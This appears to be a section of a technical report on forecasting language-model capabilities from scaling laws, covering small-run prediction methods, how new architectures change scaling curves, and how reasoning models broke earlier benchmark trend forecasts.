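OpenAI had to leave the hardest programming problems out of its GPT-4 forecast because small models never solved them. One way to include such problems is to let a small model try each one many thousands of times. Hu and colleagues' method, PassUntil, samples answers until the model has succeeded once or twice, or has made about 100,000 attempts. If the model needs K attempts for r successes, its estimated success rate is r/K.

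They found that this rate, PU, often followed the same kind of law as OpenAI's coding forecast:

−log(PU) = cN^(−α)

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants for the task. Suppose a small model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and each tenfold increase in size halves −log(PU). The success rate then goes from 0.001% to 0.3%, then to 6%, then to 24%. An ordinary test would miss the first model's ability and might miss the second's, so the rise to 6% and then 24% would look like a sudden jump.

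Hu and colleagues trained two series of models and used those with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict one with 2.4 billion. In the first series, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% on HumanEval, and the actual rate was 5.990%. Such close agreement was probably partly luck. A simpler fit to the same models predicted 6.55%, and in the second series their better method was about 3% too high on HumanEval and 19% too high on a test of guessing films from emoji. The extrapolation was also short, as the target needed only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit, even though they increased the training data along with the model size.

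Using this method, Hu and colleagues also found that improvement sped up as models grew on five of eight tasks that required following deliberately unusual examples, so a law fitted to the small models would have been too low for the larger ones. They show mathematically that a chain of reasoning steps would instead make improvement slow down, because the hardest step eventually limits the whole chain. They propose that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that one too weak to matter in small models improves faster and takes over. Curves based on this idea fit the results, but they did not look for the mechanisms inside the models.

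On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Their true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. PassUntil also does not work on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide the small differences it is meant to detect.

Snell and colleagues look for hidden abilities by fine-tuning small models on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and therefore at a smaller scale, than one that sees only a few examples in its prompt. The more examples it trains on, the earlier this happens. They describe the relationship with an *emergence law*:

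E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

E is the pretraining loss at which scores start to rise, D is the number of training examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. The forecaster fine-tunes weak models on different amounts of data, fits the curve, and extends it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the pretraining loss at which a model should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

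They tested this on four benchmarks, covering general exams, school mathematics, everyday knowledge and grammar. On all four, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. In some cases the fit needed only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. An error of 0.1 in loss can still correspond to a large difference in compute. Under the Hoffmann formula, lowering the loss from 2.1 to 2.0 takes about six times as much compute if the developer divides it optimally between model size and data. The estimates also had a fairly long tail of less likely values.

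These were backtests on abilities that larger models were already known to have. The method predicts where improvement begins but not how fast it continues.

### Better forecasts once scores are above chance

Forecasters have more to work with once small models perform better than guessing. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, went straight from compute to the score. They fitted:

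−log(Q) = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. For multiple-choice tests, Q is first corrected for guessing. On a test with four options, for example, 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 20%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted a law that predicts benchmark scores directly from training compute. They used runs of up to 6×10^21 operations to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more, on twelve benchmarks that included mathematics and programming. The largest average error on any benchmark was 5.6 percentage points, on school mathematics. They also compared the law with two versions of a two-step method, which predicts loss first and then predicts scores from the loss. The direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 points for the two-step versions. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in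 the first step carrying over into the second.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, but they used a different formula and predicted across an 80-fold to 200-fold increase in compute. Krajewski and colleagues predicted across a much smaller increase, and fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. The direct method may be better for small increases in compute, but their results don't show that it would work for large ones.

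Predictability also depends on the training recipe. When the researchers trained models only on general web text, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, so there was no curve to fit. They tested one architecture with one training setup, and they warn that the exponents may change with the recipe and that training after pretraining can alter the scores.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces general loss with a measure tied to the task. The researchers give the model a solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger AI model) and record the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens at each point. A model that cannot solve the problem alone may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step. Combining ten basic measures with eight ways of weighting tokens gives 80 *proxy metrics*. One of the basic measures is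 how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely choices. The forecaster chooses the proxy metric whose trend extrapolates best within the early part of training.

On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, the forecast from a proxy metric was off by 0.3 percentage points, while the forecast from general loss was off by 9.4. On ARC Easy, an easier set of science questions, the proxy forecast was off by 4.9 points and the loss forecast by 0.1. Over ten tests, the average error was 2.4 points for proxies, 5.9 for loss and 5.5 for compute, although proxies gave the best forecast on only five.

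These forecasts extrapolated about 18-fold from the early part of a single model's training, so they do not show that small models can predict a large model's scores.

Proxy metrics also helped to rank finished models. Among 18 reasoning models from six families, a combination of proxies had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with scores on six hard tests (1 would mean identical rankings). Loss on general web text had a correlation of only 0.36, so it is a poor way to compare models with different recipes on tests like these.

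### Use on dangerous capabilities

Snell and colleagues mention biological risk, deception and malicious software as reasons to predict abilities. But all four methods were tested on ordinary benchmarks, and the tasks closest to a dangerous capability were mostly programming.

| Method | Longest forecast tested | Test closest to a dangerous capability | Main obstacle for dangerous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
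| Repeated sampling, by Hu and colleagues | About 2.6 times the compute | Short Python programs | Needs a cheap way to check thousands of attempts |
| Fine-tuning, by Snell and colleagues | Up to 4 times the compute | Difficult programming problems | Needs training examples of the harmful task |
| Direct fits, by Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7 times the compute | Short Python programs | Small models must already beat chance |
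| *Proxy metrics* | About 18 times the compute, within one run | Competition programming, for ranking finished models only | Needs expert solutions; not tested on agents |

Cyberattack is the most promising area for repeated sampling, because a computer can check automatically whether an attack on a test system worked. The method could detect an ability early, when a normal evaluation would still score it as zero. But writing a short Python function is much simpler than carrying out a real intrusion, in which the attacker has to explore an unfamiliar system and recover from mistakes. In biology, checking an answer might require a laboratory experiment, which would make 100,000 attempts infeasible.

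Fine-tuning would require the developer to collect examples of the harmful task and train a model to do it. That may be acceptable for a small model if the developer tightly secures both the model and the examples against theft. Proxy metrics require neither this training nor a harmful answer from the model, but the developer would still need a correct written solution, which could itself be dangerous. A model may also assign high probability to an expert's solution without being able to carry out the task.

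Developers could check some of this with models they already have. A company that has kept an older family of small models could use each method to predict how the family's largest model would score on a cyber evaluation, then compare the forecasts with the actual score. This check would be most useful on tasks where the smaller models scored zero.

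## What a new architecture does to a curve fitted on small runs

The forecasting methods so far work best when the small models and the large one share an architecture. If a developer switches to a new architecture, the old curve still describes the old one, but the next large model may fall well above or below that curve. The size of the error depends on whether the new architecture shifts the curve or changes its slope.

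### A shift and a tilt

Some architecture changes have the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. Suppose each operation in the new design does the work of 1.5 operations in the old one. A run with compute C then reaches the loss that the old design would have reached with 1.5C. If the curve's exponent is −0.10, the part of the loss above the floor is 4% lower at every scale. A forecaster can measure the factor by training one small model of each design with the same compute, and then keep using the old curve with compute multiplied by 1.5.

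Other changes alter the exponent, so the gain depends on scale. In an invented example with compute C in arbitrary units, the loss above the floor is 4·C^(−0.10) for the old design and 5·C^(−0.15) for the new one.

| Compute C | Old design's loss above the floor | New design's loss above the floor | Compute the old design needs to match the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.1 times as much |
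| 10 | 3.18 | 3.54 | 0.3 times as much |
| 87 | 2.56 | 2.56 | The same |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.77 | 3.4 times as much |
| 10,000 | 1.59 | 1.26 | 11 times as much |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 107 times as much |

The old design looks better until C is about 87. A developer that compares the two designs only up to C = 50 will find the old one better every time and will probably drop the new one. Once C passes about 87, the new design's advantage grows tenfold with every hundredfold increase in compute.

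Several small runs of each design would reveal the difference in slope if the measurements were perfect, but tiny errors can greatly change the forecast. Suppose the developer trains the new design at C = 1 and C = 10, and measures the loss above the floor 1% too high in the smaller run and 1% too low in the larger one. The fitted exponent is then −0.159 instead of −0.150, and the forecast advantage at C = 10,000 is 22-fold instead of 11-fold. If the errors go the other way, it is 5-fold. The developer also has to estimate the floor, which adds another source of error.

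Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), rather than a single number. A run of the old method with compute C matches a run of the new method with compute C/f(C). If the new method shifts the scaling curve, f is constant, but if it tilts the curve, f changes with scale. They point out that a method could even make small models worse and large ones better, so nobody would discover its value without paying for a large run.

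### Ten architectures compared in 2022

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), an early large comparison from Google, covered more than 100 models with ten architectures and between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. The team pretrained all of them on the same web text, with the same tokenizer and for the same number of steps, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of language tasks.

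Several designs matched or beat the standard transformer at small sizes and fell behind as they grew. Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation whose compute grows more slowly with text length, was already behind at small sizes and fell further behind. Between its base size (224 million parameters) and its large size (739 million), its pretraining perplexity, a measure of loss, improved by 2.7%, while the transformer's improved by 8.4% over the same step. A test at small size would have shown that Performer was worse, but not that the gap would widen.

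The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, came closer to the invented example. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, its small version scored 66.2 against the transformer's 65.3, but its largest version scored 78.3 against 81.5. The early lead was less than a point, so a developer could easily have taken it for noise or for a real advantage.

ALBERT, which saves memory by using the same weights in every layer, got worse at the fine-tuned tasks as it grew. Across three sizes, its score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, fell from 77.1 to 64.3 to 27.3, even though its pretraining loss improved slightly. Tay and colleagues' version also shared weights between the part that reads the input and the part that writes the output, and they think this may explain some of the difficulty.

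The architectures ranked differently on pretraining loss than on the tasks. The largest Funnel Transformer, a design that shortens the text as it passes through the layers, had the same pretraining loss as the large standard transformer but scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, compared with 78.3 for the standard transformer. A forecaster who predicted the Funnel Transformer's loss perfectly, then used the standard transformer's curve to convert loss into a score, would have overestimated its SuperGLUE score by about 10 points.

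Tay and colleagues found that the standard transformer improved fastest with scale overall, though it was not the best design at every size. Their slopes are rough because they trained small and large models for the same number of steps, without looking for the best balance of model size and data, and they admit that they scaled the largest mixture-of-experts model poorly. They also measured a slightly worse slope for transformers with gated linear units, a component that developers have since adopted widely.

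### From the LSTM to the transformer

The best evidence that a change of architecture can change the curve's slope comes from the move from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues published a comparison of the two in November 2025 and have since revised it. When they extend the curves to the compute available in 2017, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain rises from the 7.9 and 29 already mentioned to about 77. They cite earlier estimates of between 20 and 60.

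Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for a modern transformer. With those values, the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. For a transformer with four components changed back to their 2017 style, the exponent was −0.089, so the modern version's advantage over it grows by only about 11% per tenfold increase. The researchers treat this as practically no change.

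The researchers multiplied the gains from separate experiments to predict how much compute all the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, would save. This gave a factor of 21.7, but when they combined the changes in one model, they measured a factor of 7.9. A forecaster who measures each part of a new recipe separately can therefore overestimate the combined gain.

The models in these experiments were tiny and read passages of only 128 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had linked the transformer's better scaling to its use of long passages, so the short ones may understate its advantage. The comparison also relies on a plain single-layer LSTM. A two-layer version did worse, but few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning at every size might narrow the gap.

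The curves are also extrapolated a long way. The largest transformer runs used roughly 2×10^17 operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 1.3×10^22, their figure for a leading model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that all the improvements since 2012 together reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. If the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10^16 operations, the estimate would range from 485 to 35,860. It is fairly certain that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, since the gap widened within the measured range, but the size of that advantage at the frontier is uncertain.

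A tilted curve also makes it hard to say how fast methods are improving. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all made in the same way, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Someone who sets a safety buffer in effective compute has to choose a baseline, and using an older architecture can make methods appear to improve rapidly when only the amount of compute is changing.

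### A misleading law for the same architecture

A curve can also mislead when the architecture stays the same. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues studied transformers and advised developers to spend most of any extra compute (C) on bigger models, with model size growing as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues also studied transformers and found that the two should grow at about the same rate.

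According to later studies cited by Gundlach and colleagues, three features of the experiments misled Kaplan's team. The models were small, the team did not count the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, and every run had the same warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises from zero. All three distort small runs more than large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much extra compute a developer would use by following the older advice, assuming that the Hoffmann law is correct. The excess is almost nothing at 10^19 operations, but the developer would use about 1.8 times as much compute as necessary at 10^21, about 7 times at 10^23 and about 18 times at 10^24. The two rules look equally good in small runs, so a developer would have no reason to suspect a problem. The calculation doesn't show how much compute companies wasted, because few of them have said which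 rule they followed.

The correction affected forecasts in the same way a better architecture would. Anyone who extended a curve fitted to models built on the older advice would have underestimated the next generation, which got more out of the same compute without a new design. The mistake was in a rule for adjusting the training recipe to scale, and a new series of small models can carry over this kind of mistake from the old one.

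### Designs that mostly shift the curve

Many other changes seem not to affect the exponent. Hestness and colleagues reported this in 2017 for two kinds of recurrent network and for a newer optimizer, and Gundlach and colleagues cite similar findings from Bansal and colleagues' 2022 study of machine translation. Recent work on hybrid and diffusion models mostly suggests the same.

*Hybrid models* replace some of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent or state-space layers, which carry a running memory of fixed size. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a transformer with a hybrid in which three out of every four layers are recurrent. They trained seven sizes of each, up to about a billion parameters, using the same data and optimizer settings, and fitted the Hoffmann formula to each design.

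The two designs' exponents were statistically indistinguishable. When the team gave both designs the same exponents, the hybrid had a clearly lower constant for data, 83.7 against 94.9. If nothing else differed, the other design would need about 1.8 times as much text as the hybrid to bring the data part of the loss down to the same level.

But "indistinguishable" partly reflects how imprecise the measurements were. With the exponents left free, the fitted laws predict a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer at 10^22 operations. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.14 in the hybrid's favour to 0.06 in the transformer's. Dozens of well-controlled small runs were therefore not enough to determine which design would have the lower loss at that scale, which large developers passed years ago.

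The team then trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters, and its loss was within 0.3% of the forecast, so refitting the curve for the new design worked well here. The hybrid reached the loss of the comparable transformer, Olmo 3, with 35% fewer tokens. The transformer's curve was off by 1.7% for a model with 32 billion parameters, an error about as large as the gap in loss between the two designs at 7 billion.

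Merrill and colleagues also offer a theory of why a better architecture might lower the loss curve without changing its exponent. They assume that predicting text consists of a huge number of small tasks, most of them rare. A model learns the common tasks first, and its loss falls smoothly as it learns rarer ones. The exponent then depends on how quickly the tasks get rarer, which is a property of the text. An architecture that can express more kinds of computation can learn a larger share of the tasks, or learn them from fewer examples, and this lowers the loss by a similar proportion at every scale. They also assume that a task's rarity is unrelated to whether an architecture can express it. If a new design helped mainly with rare tasks, the exponent could change.

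A new architecture might also have a different floor. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) fits a separate floor for each design and reports the lowest for its own hybrid, SambaY. Gundlach and colleagues treat the floor as a property of the text and use the same value for every model. Over a short range of compute, a lower floor and a steeper slope produce nearly the same curve, so whether a study reports a change of exponent can depend on which of the two it chooses.

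*Diffusion language models* are a larger departure. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time. A diffusion model starts with a passage of masked or scrambled tokens and restores many of them at once over several steps. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) found that the scaling curves of three kinds of diffusion model had slopes similar to the autoregressive model's, but that the diffusion models needed about 14, 23 and 32 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

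Those factors depend heavily on how researchers build and score the models. For *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models with up to 10^20 operations each. Under the usual scoring method, which gives only an upper limit on the loss, diffusion models needed 17.8 times as much compute as autoregressive ones. Scoring the same models exactly reduced the factor to 12.8. Filling in the text block by block and splitting the network into two parts lowered it to 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 for blocks of 4.

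The exponents were nearly the same, at −0.062 for the autoregressive models and between −0.062 and −0.066 for the diffusion models. If the fitted curves were extrapolated, the original diffusion design, whose curve is slightly steeper, would overtake the autoregressive one at around 10^37 operations, far beyond any feasible training run. Wang and colleagues consider their exponents valid only near the compute they tested.

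They also checked their forecasts on runs with three times the largest budget used in the fit. All three designs they tried had a loss about 1.1% higher than predicted, probably because their formula sets no minimum for the loss. But the gap between the designs was close to the forecast. In one case it was 0.262, and the forecast was 0.257. Small runs can therefore predict the difference between two designs better than the loss of either, if both deviate from the fitted curve in the same way.

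*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) suggests that diffusion models trained to correct randomly replaced tokens, instead of filling in masked ones, could eventually outscale autoregressive models. Its scaling laws come from models with at most 570 million parameters, and Sahoo and colleagues found a model of this type 23 times behind, so this remains only a possibility.

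### Designs whose advantage grows with scale

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The developer can therefore add experts, and so parameters, with little extra compute per token. Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group trained over 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) and found that the compute saving over an ordinary transformer grew with the amount of training compute. For a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, their formula implies that the saving grows by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in training compute.

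A formula fitted to training runs of up to 3×10^20 operations predicted that, at 10^22, a mixture-of-experts model would need less than a seventh of the compute of an ordinary transformer to perform as well. To test this, the researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and an ordinary transformer with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a lower loss and slightly better test scores with less than a seventh of the compute. A forecaster who had measured the reduction in compute in small runs and assumed that it was constant would have predicted a smaller reduction.

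Researchers disagree about whether this is a general rule. Gundlach and colleagues use a constant factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, taken from other studies, and *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants. Whether the rule holds may depend on how many experts a developer adds as the budget grows.

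*Looped* transformers save parameters by running the same block of layers several times. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models and found that looping uses training compute inefficiently. A model with 410 million parameters that ran its central block four times did as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. Its loss was 0.05 to 0.08 higher than that of an ordinary transformer trained with the same compute, and the gap was 0.061 in a check with about 20 times the largest compute budget used in the fit.

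In the same study, Schwethelm and colleagues fitted the Hoffmann formula separately to each of four designs. The exponents for model size ranged from 0.19 to 0.25 in no clear order, and those for data ranged from 0.27 to 0.39. Although all four fits were excellent, the researchers warn against comparing the exponents, because runs at fixed budgets don't determine them precisely. It is safer to compare the loss each design reaches at a given budget.

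*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports a change in the scaling exponent. The most effective modification was *model growth*, in which the developer copies some of the trained layers partway through training to make the network deeper. An ordinary transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute to match the growing model at 10^18 operations, and 1.55 times as much at 10^20. For a much simpler modification, which rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier version of it, the factor rose from 1.12 to 1.25 over the same range. Using the same weights in every loop increased the compute needed by a roughly constant factor, which is consistent with the idea that looping itself doesn't improve the slope.

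In a test of the forecast, a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times the largest compute budget used to fit the curve, reached a loss 0.03 lower than predicted. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer is projected to reach 2.7 at 10^25 operations.

Chen and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, amount of data and other settings separately for each design. When they reused the ordinary transformer's settings for the simpler change, the improvement in the exponent disappeared. They suggest that this is why earlier studies missed such effects. This is their most useful finding for forecasters, because a small-run comparison that finds no change in the exponent may only show that nobody has yet tuned the new design. If somebody later finds better settings, large models could improve abruptly without any visible change in architecture.

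The studies report their results as exponents, formulas or gains. To make them easier to compare, the table uses these results to show how much each design's advantage grows with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Change of design | Study | Growth in the advantage per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer | Gundlach and colleagues | About 140% |
| Transformer to mixture of experts | Tian and colleagues | About 26% |
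| 2017 transformer to modern transformer | Gundlach and colleagues | About 11% |
| Transformer to growing model | Chen and colleagues | About 9% |
| Transformer to one with rescaling between blocks | Chen and colleagues | About 6% |

Gundlach and colleagues call an 11% tilt negligible, while Chen and colleagues present a 9% tilt as a breakthrough in scaling. They disagree partly about what counts as a change. A forecaster who measured the advantage at 10^20 operations and assumed it would be the same at 10^25 would underestimate it by a factor of about 1.5 for a 9% tilt, 3 for a 26% tilt and more than 80 for a tilt like the LSTM's. None of the newer designs comes close to a factor of 80, but companies don't publish everything they try, and the comparisons mostly involve small models.

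The best design can also change when developers run out of new text. Chen and colleagues trained models on the same 100 million tokens ten times over, and looping became worthwhile. Adding loops matched the best result from adding parameters while using 2.2 times less compute, because it increased depth without giving the model more parameters that could memorize the text. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which masked diffusion models eventually overtook autoregressive ones when both reread limited data. With plenty of fresh text, these comparisons would have favoured adding parameters over looping, and autoregressive models over diffusion models.

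### Scores at the same loss

A new architecture can also change how loss relates to ability, so a forecast may fail even if the developer has refitted the loss curve correctly.

The clearest evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues trained families of models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens (*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, 2025). Adding experts always lowered the pretraining loss, and scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, improved as the loss fell. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved only up to a point, then got worse as the loss kept falling.

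Models with the same pretraining loss did better at mathematics if they used more experts, and so more compute, per token. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that knowledge depends on the total number of parameters, while reasoning also needs enough computation per token and enough training text per parameter. Neither reinforcement learning nor giving the models more attempts at each problem removed the difference. A curve fitted to ordinary transformers could therefore overestimate the mathematical ability of a model with very many experts.

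On some tasks, loss still predicts performance when the architecture changes. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that task errors mostly followed pretraining loss closely, regardless of how many experts a model had. On some tasks, though, models that used a smaller share of their parameters did worse than their loss implied. Wang and colleagues compared autoregressive and diffusion models on eight tests of language, common sense and science. At the three largest training budgets, ranking the models by average accuracy gave exactly the same order as ranking them by loss.

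In Olmo Hybrid, the hybrid model's advantage over the transformer depended on the subject. The 7-billion-parameter hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens than the transformer to reach the same loss, and 49% fewer to reach the same MMLU score. At the end of the main pretraining stage, it was 3.7 points ahead in mathematics but 2.5 points behind in programming. After a further stage of training on selected data, it was slightly ahead in programming too. A forecast of programming ability based on the hybrid's lower loss would therefore have wrongly put it ahead at the end of the main stage, though it would have been right after the further stage.

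Sahoo and colleagues found an even sharper reversal when they trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens. The autoregressive model won all six multiple-choice tests, often by a wide margin. But after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, a diffusion model with a worse loss scored 65.8% on GSM8K against the autoregressive model's 62.9%. A forecaster who ranked the models by loss would have picked the wrong one for mathematics, although the lead is only three points on one test, and Sahoo and colleagues caution that losses are not strictly comparable between different kinds of diffusion model.

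A developer that adopts a new architecture can check with little compute whether it changes the link between loss and ability, by training small models of the old and new designs to the same loss and giving both the same tests. For tasks on which both models score zero, the developer would have to assume that the old link still holds.

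## What reinforcement learning and reasoning models did to the forecasts

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, o1-preview and o1-mini. It had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem at length before answering. Their release tested the claim that a trend across model families already accounts for new inventions.

### A gain that the compute figures missed

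Reasoning training raised test scores but added little to the training compute that forecasters counted. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain of o1 over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve from compute to score for OpenAI's GPT series, found the compute that corresponded to o1's score, and divided that compute by GPT-4o's.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, reasoning training improved performance about as much as a 9-fold increase in training compute would have. Across several tests and pairs of models, estimates of this equivalent increase ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10-fold. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. A forecaster who entered o1's exact compute into the old curve would therefore have underestimated its equivalent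 compute by a factor of about eight.

The estimate is rough, partly because Epoch AI had to guess which models shared a base. For example, it treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Some of the gain came from longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by 10 to 20. For the Claude models, training and longer thinking seemed to contribute about equally. Forecasters now also have to guess how much compute people will use for each answer.

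The gain varied so much from task to task that no single factor could have corrected the old forecasts. Reasoning models did much better on competition mathematics but hardly better at writing fiction or guessing a photograph's location. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that had suitable pairs of models to compare. It suspects that reinforcement learning helps most where a computer can check the answer. But reasoning models also did well on a test of open-ended creativity, and Epoch AI thought it hard to predict how much a particular benchmark would benefit.

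### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combination of several mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was one straight line through all the models. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A third allowed at most one bend, and the other five could curve upwards at various rates. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

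A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so they tested the curves with an expanding window, adding one model at a time. Their main error measure covered the six months after each cut-off.

On three of the four measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their line rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not focused on in reinforcement learning. But WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which could be too little to show a real change.

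The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have worked hardest. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have accelerated as much. It also notes that developers made several changes within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, so the study can't show which mattered most.

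Several of the upward curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, but they lead to different forecasts. If a one-time change of method caused the acceleration, progress should continue at the new, steady pace. But if progress is speeding up continuously, a straight line fitted to the reasoning models will soon underestimate it too.

The date of the break is uncertain too. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI required the old and new trend lines to meet and estimated that the ECI trend bent on 8 April 2024, five months before o1's release. The 90% interval, March 2023 to August 2024, ends before that release. A similar analysis of METR's data put the bend in October 2024.

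The April date may result from requiring the lines to meet. If scores jump in September, a connected line has to start climbing earlier to fit them. Epoch AI's later data support this explanation. The separate lines for the two kinds of model, extended backwards, cross in about February 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model.

### How far the old trend fell short

Epoch AI published new trend lines in September 2026, using scores as of 1 September. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models.

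In late September 2024, the best non-reasoning model was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a score of 132.7. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, about 1.7 years later. At the old pace, the forecast for that date is:

132.7 + 6 × 1.7 = 142.9

Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, so the forecast was almost 20 points too low. That is about the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At 6 points a year, the best score would not have reached 162.5 until 2029.

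The forecast would still have been wrong with a different estimate of the old pace. The figure of 6 points a year includes a few non-reasoning models that came out after o1. A line fitted to only the six record-setting models up to September 2024 rises by 3.6 points a year and gives 137 for June 2026. The earlier analysis, which included models from before 2023, estimated 8.3 points a year, which gives 147.

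The forecast error grew gradually. When o1-mini appeared, the line for reasoning models was less than 5 points above the old one, and the difference in slope added over 13 more points by June 2026. The first reasoning model scored 136.6, just inside the old line's 90% prediction interval, which extended to 137.7. The full version of o1, released that December, scored 142.7, clearly outside the interval.

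Models without reasoning training stayed close to the old trend. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 137.6, about 2 points above the old trend line. This is good evidence that the change in training method caused the break, because the old forecast still worked for models trained the old way.

A forecaster who suspected a break could have fitted a new trend to reasoning models alone. The table shows straight lines through the first few record-setting reasoning models, extended to June 2026. The scores come from the September 2026 data, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly different scores.

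| Basis of the forecast | Date of the latest model used | Forecast for June 2026 | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace of 6 points a year | September 2024 | 142.9 | 19.6 too low |
| First two reasoning models | December 2024 | 176.5 | 14.0 too high |
| First three | March 2025 | 162.6 | 0.1 too high |
| First four | April 2025 | 164.5 | 2.0 too high |
| First five | June 2025 | 162.6 | 0.1 too high |

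The new training method soon produced a regular trend of its own, which took roughly half a year to become usable. Two models were too few to establish it, but by April 2025 the new trend line was good enough to forecast the next 14 months. The near-perfect results involve some luck, and the forecaster would have had to discard all the older data based on only three or four models.

A later record score suggests that even this line may now be too low. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 174. The September line gives 168 for that date, with a 90% interval that ends just below 174. Epoch AI changed its statistical method for calculating the index that month, but scores from before and after the change can be compared to within a point or so. Epoch AI's *Methodology* still fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in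 *The Epoch Brief*, scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about a point on average.

Bogaart and colleagues point out that one record isn't much evidence. But METR also investigated progress inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI systems doing AI research.

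Anthropic's public models show a similar change. Their best ECI score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5. Part of the speedup was catching up, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been about 3 points behind the best model from any company. If AI research by AI systems explains the rest, the trend can change again without a new training method.

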